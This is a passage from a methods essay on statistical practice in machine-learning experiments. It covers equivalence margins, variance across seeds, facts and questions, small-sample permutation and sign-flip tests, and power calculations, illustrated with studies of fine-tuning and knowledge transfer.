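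A replication can take its margin from the original study. Lakens describes a proposal to use the effect that the original experiment had a 33% chance of detecting. If the replication excludes effects that large, the original experiment was too small to reliably detect whatever effect exists. For example, an experiment with 21 people per group found that exposure to organic food made moral judgements harsher. The rule gives a margin of 0.38 points on a seven-point scale. A larger replication found a difference of 0.03 points and excluded effects of 0.38 or more (p = 0.004). The same rule would work for replicating a striking case of transfer reported from two or three seeds.

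If there are no better grounds for choosing the margin, Lakens suggests setting it at the smallest effect that the experiment has the resources to test. This at least exposes weak experiments, because researchers with very few runs would have to declare a very large margin. But it doesn't show that smaller effects are unimportant, and Lakens notes that other researchers may find them interesting.

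*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* set its margin at 5 points partly because scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 to 4 points. It argues that a difference inside the margin can't be told apart from this noise. That is true when comparing two single runs, but averaging over many runs can reveal a much smaller difference. The paper's better argument is that 5 points is below any difference that would matter to an attacker trying to recover the forgotten material.

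Halving the equivalence margin quadruples the number of questions needed, which gives researchers a reason to prefer a wider margin. For typical compressed models on MMLU, a popular knowledge test, Singh calculates that researchers need 962 questions to show equivalence within 3 points, 2,164 to show it within 2 points, and 8,656 to show it within 1 point.

### A margin fixed in advance, or the tightest bound

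A margin means little if the experimenter chooses it after seeing the data. The three Korean gains of 1, 4 and 7 points have a 90% interval from −1.1 to 9.1, so anyone who has seen that interval can claim equivalence by choosing a margin of 10 points. If the experimenter fixed the margin beforehand, readers know that the claim could have failed.

Two papers from 2026 avoid the choice by reporting the smallest margin at which the equivalence test would have succeeded. This is the distance from zero to the further end of the 90% interval:

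tightest bound = |M| + t\*·SE.

For the four experiments in the table of outcomes, the tightest bounds are 9.1, 5.7, 4.8 and 1.7 points. In repeated experiments, the true effect would exceed such a bound at most 5% of the time. An experimenter can honestly report the number as long as they present it as a bound. But even a poor experiment has a bound, so the reader still has to judge whether the number is small.

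In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied what happens when a newer version of a language model replaces an older one as a judge of research proposals. They tested whether giving both versions the same facts would bring their scores closer together. The gap shrank by 0.060 standard deviations (95% interval −0.039 to 0.158), and they report that the data exclude effects of 0.143 or more, the upper end of the 90% interval. They conclude that supplying the same facts does not fix the problem. The bound does exclude a complete fix, since the gap was about 0.3 standard deviations in each of the two model families on a set of specially constructed test proposals. But a reduction of nearly half that gap remains possible.

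*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) gives a much tighter bound. Ferrara altered the internal computation of language models and asked them whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of trials with and without a change, the AUROC was about 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing. The tightest bound on the models' advantage over guessing was 0.15 percentage points. With so many trials, even a uselessly small effect could be statistically significant, so the bound is more informative than a p-value. Ferrara did not fix a margin in advance, but this does little harm because hardly anyone would argue that an advantage below 0.15 points matters in practice.

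A tight bound is only convincing if the experiment could have found an effect. Careless work usually makes a difference harder to detect, so it can make an equivalence test more likely to succeed. If a scoring program rejected every Korean answer, all the gains would be zero and would fall within any equivalence margin. Gao and colleagues' strict scoring came close to this when it gave zero to both taught and control facts. Ferrara guarded against the problem by fine-tuning one model to report the changes. That model correctly identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered trials, which showed that the procedure could detect the ability when it was present. In a transfer experiment, a model trained directly on the Korean questions could serve the same purpose.

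The average change can also be near zero because gains and losses cancel out. Singh compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 cases. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 cases, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. A model taught facts in English could likewise improve on some Korean questions and get worse on others. To rule out transfer for individual facts, an experimenter therefore has to look at more than the mean gain.

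The bound also applies only to what the experimenter measured. When asked whether its computation had changed, one of Ferrara's models always gave the same answer, so its answers contained no information about the change. But its stated confidence tended to be lower when there had been a change, with an AUROC of 0.647. Similarly, an experimenter might show that correct Korean answers rose by less than 5 points even though the probability the model assigned to the right answer rose considerably on nearly every question.

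## How many training runs are enough?

Teaching a model invented facts and testing them in Korean involves three samples. The experimenter uses a few seeds out of many possible ones, a few questions out of many possible ones, and a few facts out of all those anyone could invent. Any other choice would have given a somewhat different gain. If every run teaches and tests the same facts, the three sources add up as follows:

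variance of the mean gain = σ_seed²/S + σ_fact²/F + σ_question²/(F·Q).

S is the number of seeds, F the number of facts, and Q the number of questions per fact. Each σ is the standard deviation from one source of variation, and the standard error is the square root of the total. The formula leaves out interactions, such as when only some runs learn a given fact well.

The table assumes standard deviations of 3 points between seeds, 10 between facts and 40 between questions.

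| Seeds | Facts | Questions per fact | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 200 | 3.7 |
| 12 | 10 | 20 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 100 | 20 | 2.2 |
| 12 | 100 | 20 | 1.6 |

Asking more questions per fact shrinks only the last term. Ten times as many questions would lower the standard error from 4.6 to 3.7 points, and an unlimited number would lower it only to 3.6. With three seeds, the standard error can't fall below 3/√3, or 1.7 points, however many facts or questions are used.

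### Why more questions cannot replace more seeds

Knopov and Shvai prove a simpler version of the formula for seeds and test questions. If each run answers its own random sample of questions, the variance of one run's score is σ² + v, where σ² comes from the seed and v from the questions. Averaging n runs divides both parts by n, but a longer test reduces only v.

Many researchers calculate confidence intervals by resampling the test questions while keeping the trained models fixed. Knopov and Shvai simulated this for two equally good training methods. When variation between seeds dominated, intervals that should have contained the true difference 95% of the time contained it about 53% of the time. Adding runs did not help, because the intervals became narrower but still left out the variation between seeds. Such an interval is valid for comparing two particular trained models, but not for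 comparing the methods that produced them.

Usually every run answers the same questions, so v should not be added separately. The scatter between runs already includes everything that matters for a conclusion about those questions. Knopov and Shvai show this with 25 versions of the language model BERT on SST-2, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. All 25 versions got the same 82% of the questions right, so their scores differed little. An experimenter would need five runs per method to show equivalence within one point, but adding v would wrongly raise that to 20. The conclusion from five runs would apply only to this set of questions.

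The variation in scores between seeds also depends heavily on the test. When the same BERT versions were fine-tuned with the same recipe, their scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 points on one language test, 0.5 on SST-2 and 6.1 on a small test of logical entailment. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a standard deviation measured on one test applies to another.

### One fact is a sample of one

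Psychologists studying words faced a problem similar to that of generalising from a few facts. Clark (1973), in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, criticised them for treating the words in an experiment as fixed. Suppose people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. A test based on the variation between people can show that other people would also read these nouns faster than these verbs. But the 20 nouns might be unusually easy, so the test doesn't show that people read nouns in general faster than verbs.

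In experiments on fictional facts, the seeds correspond to the people and the facts to the words. With ten seeds and 500 questions about baking temperatures, an experimenter could measure precisely how far the claim about cakes spreads but would still know very little about how far other facts spread. For example, the claims about mathematics and the dwarf planet had quite different effects in the same probing study.

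Ignoring the variation between words can produce many false positives. Forster and Dickinson simulated this in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that in extreme cases the false-positive rate was at least ten times the intended one. For a test at the 5% level, at least half of all experiments without a real effect would appear to show one. Researchers have often tried to solve this with two separate analyses, one by participants and one by stimuli. According to *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, this is better than ignoring the stimuli but does not keep the false-positive rate at its intended level. Doing so requires a single statistical model that includes the variation between participants and between stimuli.

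The choice of design can help too. Suppose an experimenter can afford 24 runs and teaches one fact per run, with the same standard deviations of 10 points between facts and 3 between seeds. Leaving aside the variation between questions, the standard error is

- √(100/8 + 9/24) = 3.6 points for eight facts with three seeds each, and
- √(100/24 + 9/24) = 2.1 points for 24 facts with one seed each.

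The second design is better for a claim about facts in general, because every run adds a new fact as well as a new seed. Slocum and colleagues' 24 separately implanted claims are useful for this reason, even without many repetitions of each. But this design can't show whether a surprising result for one fact was due to the fact or the seed. Psychologists face a similar choice when they divide a fixed number of trials among participants. *How Many Participants?* found in simulations with real reaction times that power tended to be highest with many participants and few trials each.

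*Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) points out that most standard power formulas do not cover experiments in which a sample of people sees a sample of stimuli. For reaction-time experiments, it recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition, for example 40 people responding to 40 words. Those numbers don't carry over to language models, but very few experiments on fictional facts have close to 40 seeds and 40 facts.

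### The base model has no seeds

The base model is one fixed checkpoint. If it always picks the most probable next word, its answers never change, so only the trained model's score varies with the seed. With n seeds, the standard error of the average gain over the base model is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the trained model's scores across runs. The t-test has n − 1 degrees of freedom, and with fewer degrees of freedom, a gain must be larger relative to its standard error to be statistically significant.

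The placebo model is also trained, so its score varies with the seed too. If both arms have n seeds and the same standard deviation s, the standard error of the difference is s·√(2/n), and the test has 2(n − 1) degrees of freedom. With ten seeds per arm and a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% interval extends 2.8 points to each side, compared with 2.1 for the gain over the base model. Training a single placebo model and treating its score as fixed would ignore the chance that its score was unusually high or low.

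The opposite mistake is to enter the base model's score several times, as if it came from several runs. For gains of 1, 4 and 7 points, the correct test gives a p-value of 0.15. Entering the same base score three times and running an ordinary two-sample test lowers it to 0.08, because that test uses four degrees of freedom when there are only two. The standard error is the same in both tests.

### What two or three runs can show

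With few seeds, a confidence interval extends many standard errors to each side of the mean, because the experimenter estimates the standard deviation from the same few runs. The table gives the number of standard errors, from the t-distribution, and the resulting interval width for a gain over base if the runs have a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Seeds | Multiplier, 95% interval | Points to each side | Multiplier, 90% interval | Points to each side |
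|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 27.0 | 6.31 | 13.4 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 7.5 | 2.92 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 3.7 | 2.13 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 2.1 | 1.83 | 1.7 |

With three seeds and a margin of 5 points, an equivalence test would fail here even if the mean gain were exactly zero, because the 90% interval extends 5.1 points to each side of the mean. Going from two seeds to three improves precision more than adding any later seed.

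The t-test assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution, which three runs are too few to check. A permutation test avoids this assumption. To compare three trained models with three placebo models, the experimenter lists all 20 ways of dividing the six scores into two groups of three. If the training made no difference, every division is equally likely, so the p-value is the share of divisions with a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. If all three trained models beat all three placebo models, only the observed division and its mirror image are that extreme, which gives a two-sided p-value of 2/20, or 0.10. Three runs against three can't give a smaller p-value, even if the trained models score 90% and the placebo models 5%. With four runs against four, there are 70 divisions, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.03.

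Gains over base need a different test, because there is no second group of runs to shuffle. A sign-flip test calculates how often the mean gain would be at least as far from zero as the observed mean if each gain were equally likely to be positive or negative. With n seeds there are 2ⁿ combinations of signs, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ, which is 0.25 for three seeds, 0.063 for five and 0.031 for six. An experimenter needs at least six seeds to reach p < 0.05 without assuming a normal distribution. With eight pairs of runs, Jang and colleagues could reach p = 0.008.

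These limits matter for gains of a few points, which is the size usually seen in the more distant transfer contexts. If three runs raise a score from 0% to 98%, the effect is clear without a p-value.

### Why significant results from small studies are too large

Suppose the true gain in Korean is 2 points, and the standard error is known to be 2 points. A result is significant only if the measured gain is at least 3.9 points, almost twice the true gain. About 17% of such experiments would produce a significant result, and their average measured gain would be 5 points. This overestimate occurs even when every calculation is correct, because the measured gain reaches the threshold only when chance pushes it up.

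With higher power, statistically significant results overstate the true gain only slightly. If the true gain were 6.5 points, the experiment would detect it about 90% of the time, and the significant results would average 6.9 points.

With very few seeds, the runs may also give similar results by chance. The estimated standard error is then too small, and a modest gain can pass as significant.

The exaggeration can also make later replications too small. If the true gain is 2 points but someone plans a replication to detect a gain of 5, they will use about a sixth of the runs they need. The replication will probably fail, and it may look as if there was never an effect. Testing ten transfer contexts and highlighting the one with the largest gain creates the same exaggeration within one study.

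*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations by Bouthillier and colleagues in which comparisons with one run per method showed a false improvement about one time in ten and missed three in four real ones. To avoid reading too much into small differences in their own results, Alderete and colleagues calculate the smallest effect they would have had an 80% chance of detecting in each comparison. If the observed difference is smaller, they report only an upper limit on the effect, even when the interval excludes zero.

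### Calculating the number of runs

Knopov and Shvai calculate that their comparison, which had about a 3% chance of showing equivalence within 0.01 AUROC with two runs per method, would have needed twelve for an 80% chance. Their formula follows from two requirements:

1. The 90% interval must lie inside the margin m. It extends 1.645 standard errors to each side, so the observed difference must be closer to zero than m − 1.645·SE.
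2. If the true difference is zero, 80% of observed differences fall within 1.282 standard errors of zero. For 80% power, m − 1.645·SE must therefore be at least 1.282·SE.

Together these require m ≥ (1.645 + 1.282)·SE. The standard error of the difference is √(2(σ² + v)/n), so the number of runs per arm is

n ≥ 2(σ² + v)(1.645 + 1.282)² / m².

If all runs answer the same questions, the observed variance between runs replaces σ² + v. With a standard deviation of 3 points and a margin of 5,

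n ≥ 2 × 9 × 8.56 / 25 = 6.2,

which means seven runs per arm. This treats the standard deviation as known. Using t-distributions instead of the normal distribution, as Knopov and Shvai do for small experiments, raises the answer to eight. A comparison with the fixed base model drops the factor of 2, and the same method gives five runs in total, compared with sixteen for the two arms.

Eight runs per arm are enough only if the true difference is zero. If it is 2 points, still well inside the 5-point margin, the experiment needs 14 per arm. In Knopov and Shvai's example, the requirement rises from 12 runs to about 42 if the true difference equals the small one they observed. Halving the margin to 2.5 points also raises the requirement, from 8 runs per arm to 26 if the true difference is zero.

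Knopov and Shvai checked the formula on 1,000 small image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. They repeatedly drew two groups of these networks and tested whether the groups were equivalent. With twelve runs per group, the formula predicted 83% power, and the measured power was 79%. The formula is unreliable below five runs, so they recommend using at least five even when it gives a smaller number.

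### A pilot can badly underestimate the scatter

The formula needs a standard deviation, which is hard to estimate accurately from a few runs. If three runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% interval for the true value is 1.6 to 18.9 points. The required number of runs depends on the square of the standard deviation, so it could be anywhere from the minimum of five to about 244 per arm. In Knopov and Shvai's case, with two runs per method, the required number could be anywhere from 4 to 3,542. Assuming equal scatter in both methods narrows the range to between 4 and about 430, which is still too wide to set a budget.

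They recommend a pilot with four to six runs per method. With five, the number of runs actually needed would usually be between 0.5 and 3.7 times the estimate. They tried the full procedure on the 1,000 networks. In each attempt, they used five pilot runs per group, applied the formula to estimate how many runs the test needed, and then did the test on new runs. The test showed equivalence in 60% or 66% of attempts, depending on the margin, short of the 80% target. About two-thirds of the pilots had produced estimates that were too low.

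One cause was that a minority of seeds produced much worse networks. About 60% of the time, ten pilot runs include none of the worst 5% of seeds, so the pilots usually made training look more consistent than it was. Knopov and Shvai raised the success rates to 78% and 80% by planning with the upper end of a one-sided 80% interval for the variance, but this needed about one and a half times as many runs. In the example with a margin of 5 points, a standard deviation of 3 from ten pilot runs would then mean about twelve runs per arm instead of eight.

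Rare failures can also make the equivalence test misleading. If one training run in ten fails outright, five runs will include no failure 59% of the time, so two methods can look equivalent even though one fails more often. Experimenters should look at the individual scores as well as the mean, and report how often runs fail.

### Three seeds against five conclusions

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, discovered late how much their scores varied with the random seed. They had fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek, and accuracy had not improved. For several weeks they blamed their training text and built five more versions of it. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%.

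The range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of training data or recipe that the researchers had been interpreting from single runs, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. To detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power, they would have needed about 11 seeds per arm. Detecting an effect of 3.2 points would have taken about 40. They didn't have the resources for either. One accuracy effect did hold up, a difference of 6.9 points between training recipes, with a p-value of 0.0008 in a permutation test on 15 separately trained models.

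That model scored low partly because it left out the requested answer line on 41% of the questions, while the other two left it out on 10% and 3%. In an experiment on fictional facts, a run like this could easily look like failed transfer. Other measures barely changed with the seed. All three models reasoned in Greek almost all the time, and their reasoning was typically between 132 and 152 words long. Three runs may therefore be enough for one measure and far too few for another in the same experiment.

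Kirouane and Petrocheilos do not always apply this lesson to their own null results. Under the heading "Data selection does nothing", they compare a model trained on carefully selected examples with one trained on randomly chosen ones. The scores were 69.5% and 69.0%. If single runs have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 6.2 points, so selection might still help or hurt by several points.

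### Fifteen seeds and the wrong learning rate

Alderete and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on a task where a model labels prompts as safe or unsafe. They used a model with 400 million weights, ran 15 seeds per method and fixed a margin of 2 points in advance. Full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 1.2 to 3.0 points, so they could conclude that full fine-tuning was better but could not tell whether its advantage was smaller than 2 points.

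With three seeds, the same means and standard deviations would have given a 95% interval of almost ±5 points. The difference would have gone undetected, and someone could have reported that the methods performed equally well.

But the difference came from the learning rates, which Alderete and colleagues had set to conventional values for each method. When they chose both rates with the same search and repeated the comparison with 15 seeds, LoRA led by 0.4 points, with a 90% interval of 0.0 to 0.8 points, well inside the margin. Adding seeds to the first comparison had made its result more precise but had not made the comparison fair.

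The better learning rate also reduced LoRA's standard deviation from 2.0 points to 0.7. The number of runs needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so using a few runs to find stable settings can eliminate the need for many later. In a transfer experiment, it makes sense to choose those settings using facts outside the final test.

### An equivalence claim from three runs

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) claim in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* that five model designs are equivalent to within about 1 point of perplexity, a measure that is lower when a model predicts text better. In these models, each token passes through a few of many small subnetworks, and the designs differ in how the model chooses those subnetworks. They trained each design with three seeds, and all ten pairs passed their equivalence test.

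That test resampled batches of test text, so it left out the variation between seeds. The paper also reports the score of every run. The Wide design scored 33.93, 34.35 and 34.37, and the Deep design scored 34.62, 34.67 and 34.67. A t-test on these run scores gives a mean difference of 0.44, with Deep higher and a 90% interval from 0.02 to 0.85. That interval lies inside the margin, as do the intervals for the other nine pairs.

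The claim therefore holds under the correct test, at least at this margin. Three runs were enough because the margin was about eight times the average standard deviation between seeds, 0.12. With a margin of half a point, several pairs would have failed. The designs do differ somewhat, with means spanning 0.60 points, five times the average standard deviation, although Ternovtsii and Bilak describe the effects as modest relative to seed variation.

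The equivalence margin is harder to defend. Part of its justification comes from the same experiments, so readers can't tell whether it was fixed beforehand. On three tests of reasoning and common sense, only one of nine comparisons showed equivalence within 2 percentage points.

Three runs can also mean three evaluations of the same trained model. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) evaluated existing models three times per condition and reported that encouraging longer reasoning made no difference beyond 5%. Repeated evaluations are reasonable for a claim about those particular models. For a claim about a fine-tuning recipe, they would measure randomness in the answers but not variation between training runs.

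Guo and colleagues also explain why they did not calculate bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed scores. Three scores can be resampled in 27 equally likely ways, which produce only ten different sets. The lowest score is drawn all three times in 1 of the 27, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end. The interval therefore runs from the lowest score to the highest. If scores scatter symmetrically around the true mean, such an interval contains the mean only 75% of the time.

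### When runs are expensive

Researchers may not have the compute for eight runs per arm. A fine-tuning run on a large model may take days, and an experiment with several arms and training texts needs many runs. But some of the work doesn't grow with the number of seeds. In SDF, for example, the experimenters can write the synthetic documents once and use them in every run. The conclusion then applies only to that set of documents, because a new set might teach the fact better or worse. A run has to repeat every random step that the claim is meant to cover, and Knopov and Shvai make the same point about BERT.

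Experimenters can also get more from each run by **pairing** measurements, such as the gains on taught and control facts in the same model. If the two scores each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). With a standard deviation of 3 points for each score and a correlation of 0.8, the difference has a standard deviation of 1.9 points. If the correlation is below 0.5, the difference varies more than the gain on taught facts alone.

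Giving two arms the same seeds is a less reliable form of pairing. When Knopov and Shvai compared training settings for image classifiers, runs with the same seed had correlations of −0.23 and −0.44. At those correlations, a paired experiment would have needed 18 and 14 pairs, while an unpaired one would have needed 14 and 10 runs per arm. The same seed may fix the order of the examples, but that order can affect two training recipes in unrelated ways.

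Teaching **more facts per run** reduces the variation from facts and questions and takes little extra compute. It doesn't reduce the seed variation that all facts in a run share, and the facts may interfere with each other, as O'Neill and colleagues found when they taught twenty in a row. Swapping the taught and control facts between runs also helps. Raaijmakers and Schrijnemakers (1999), in *How to deal with 'the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy'*, discuss this kind of counterbalancing as a way to control variation between words.

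A smaller model is often the option that needs the least compute. Jang and colleagues could run eight seeds because their main model had only 410 million weights. An experimenter could establish an effect with many seeds on a small model, then use two or three runs to check whether a large model shows something similar. Those few runs can confirm a large effect but can't rule out a small one.

A wider margin also reduces the number of runs needed. On the small entailment test where BERT's scores had a standard deviation of 6.1 points, showing equivalence within one point would take 636 runs per method, while showing it within five points would take 27. The margin still has to suit the decision at hand.

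If none of this is enough, the experimenter can still make a weaker claim. For example, if three seeds gave gains of 1, 4 and 7 points in Korean, an accurate report would list all three gains with their confidence interval and state that the result is inconclusive. It could still describe the three trained models in detail, including which questions they answered correctly. Publishing the score of every run is easy and lets others combine the results with their own runs or repeat the analysis with a better test.
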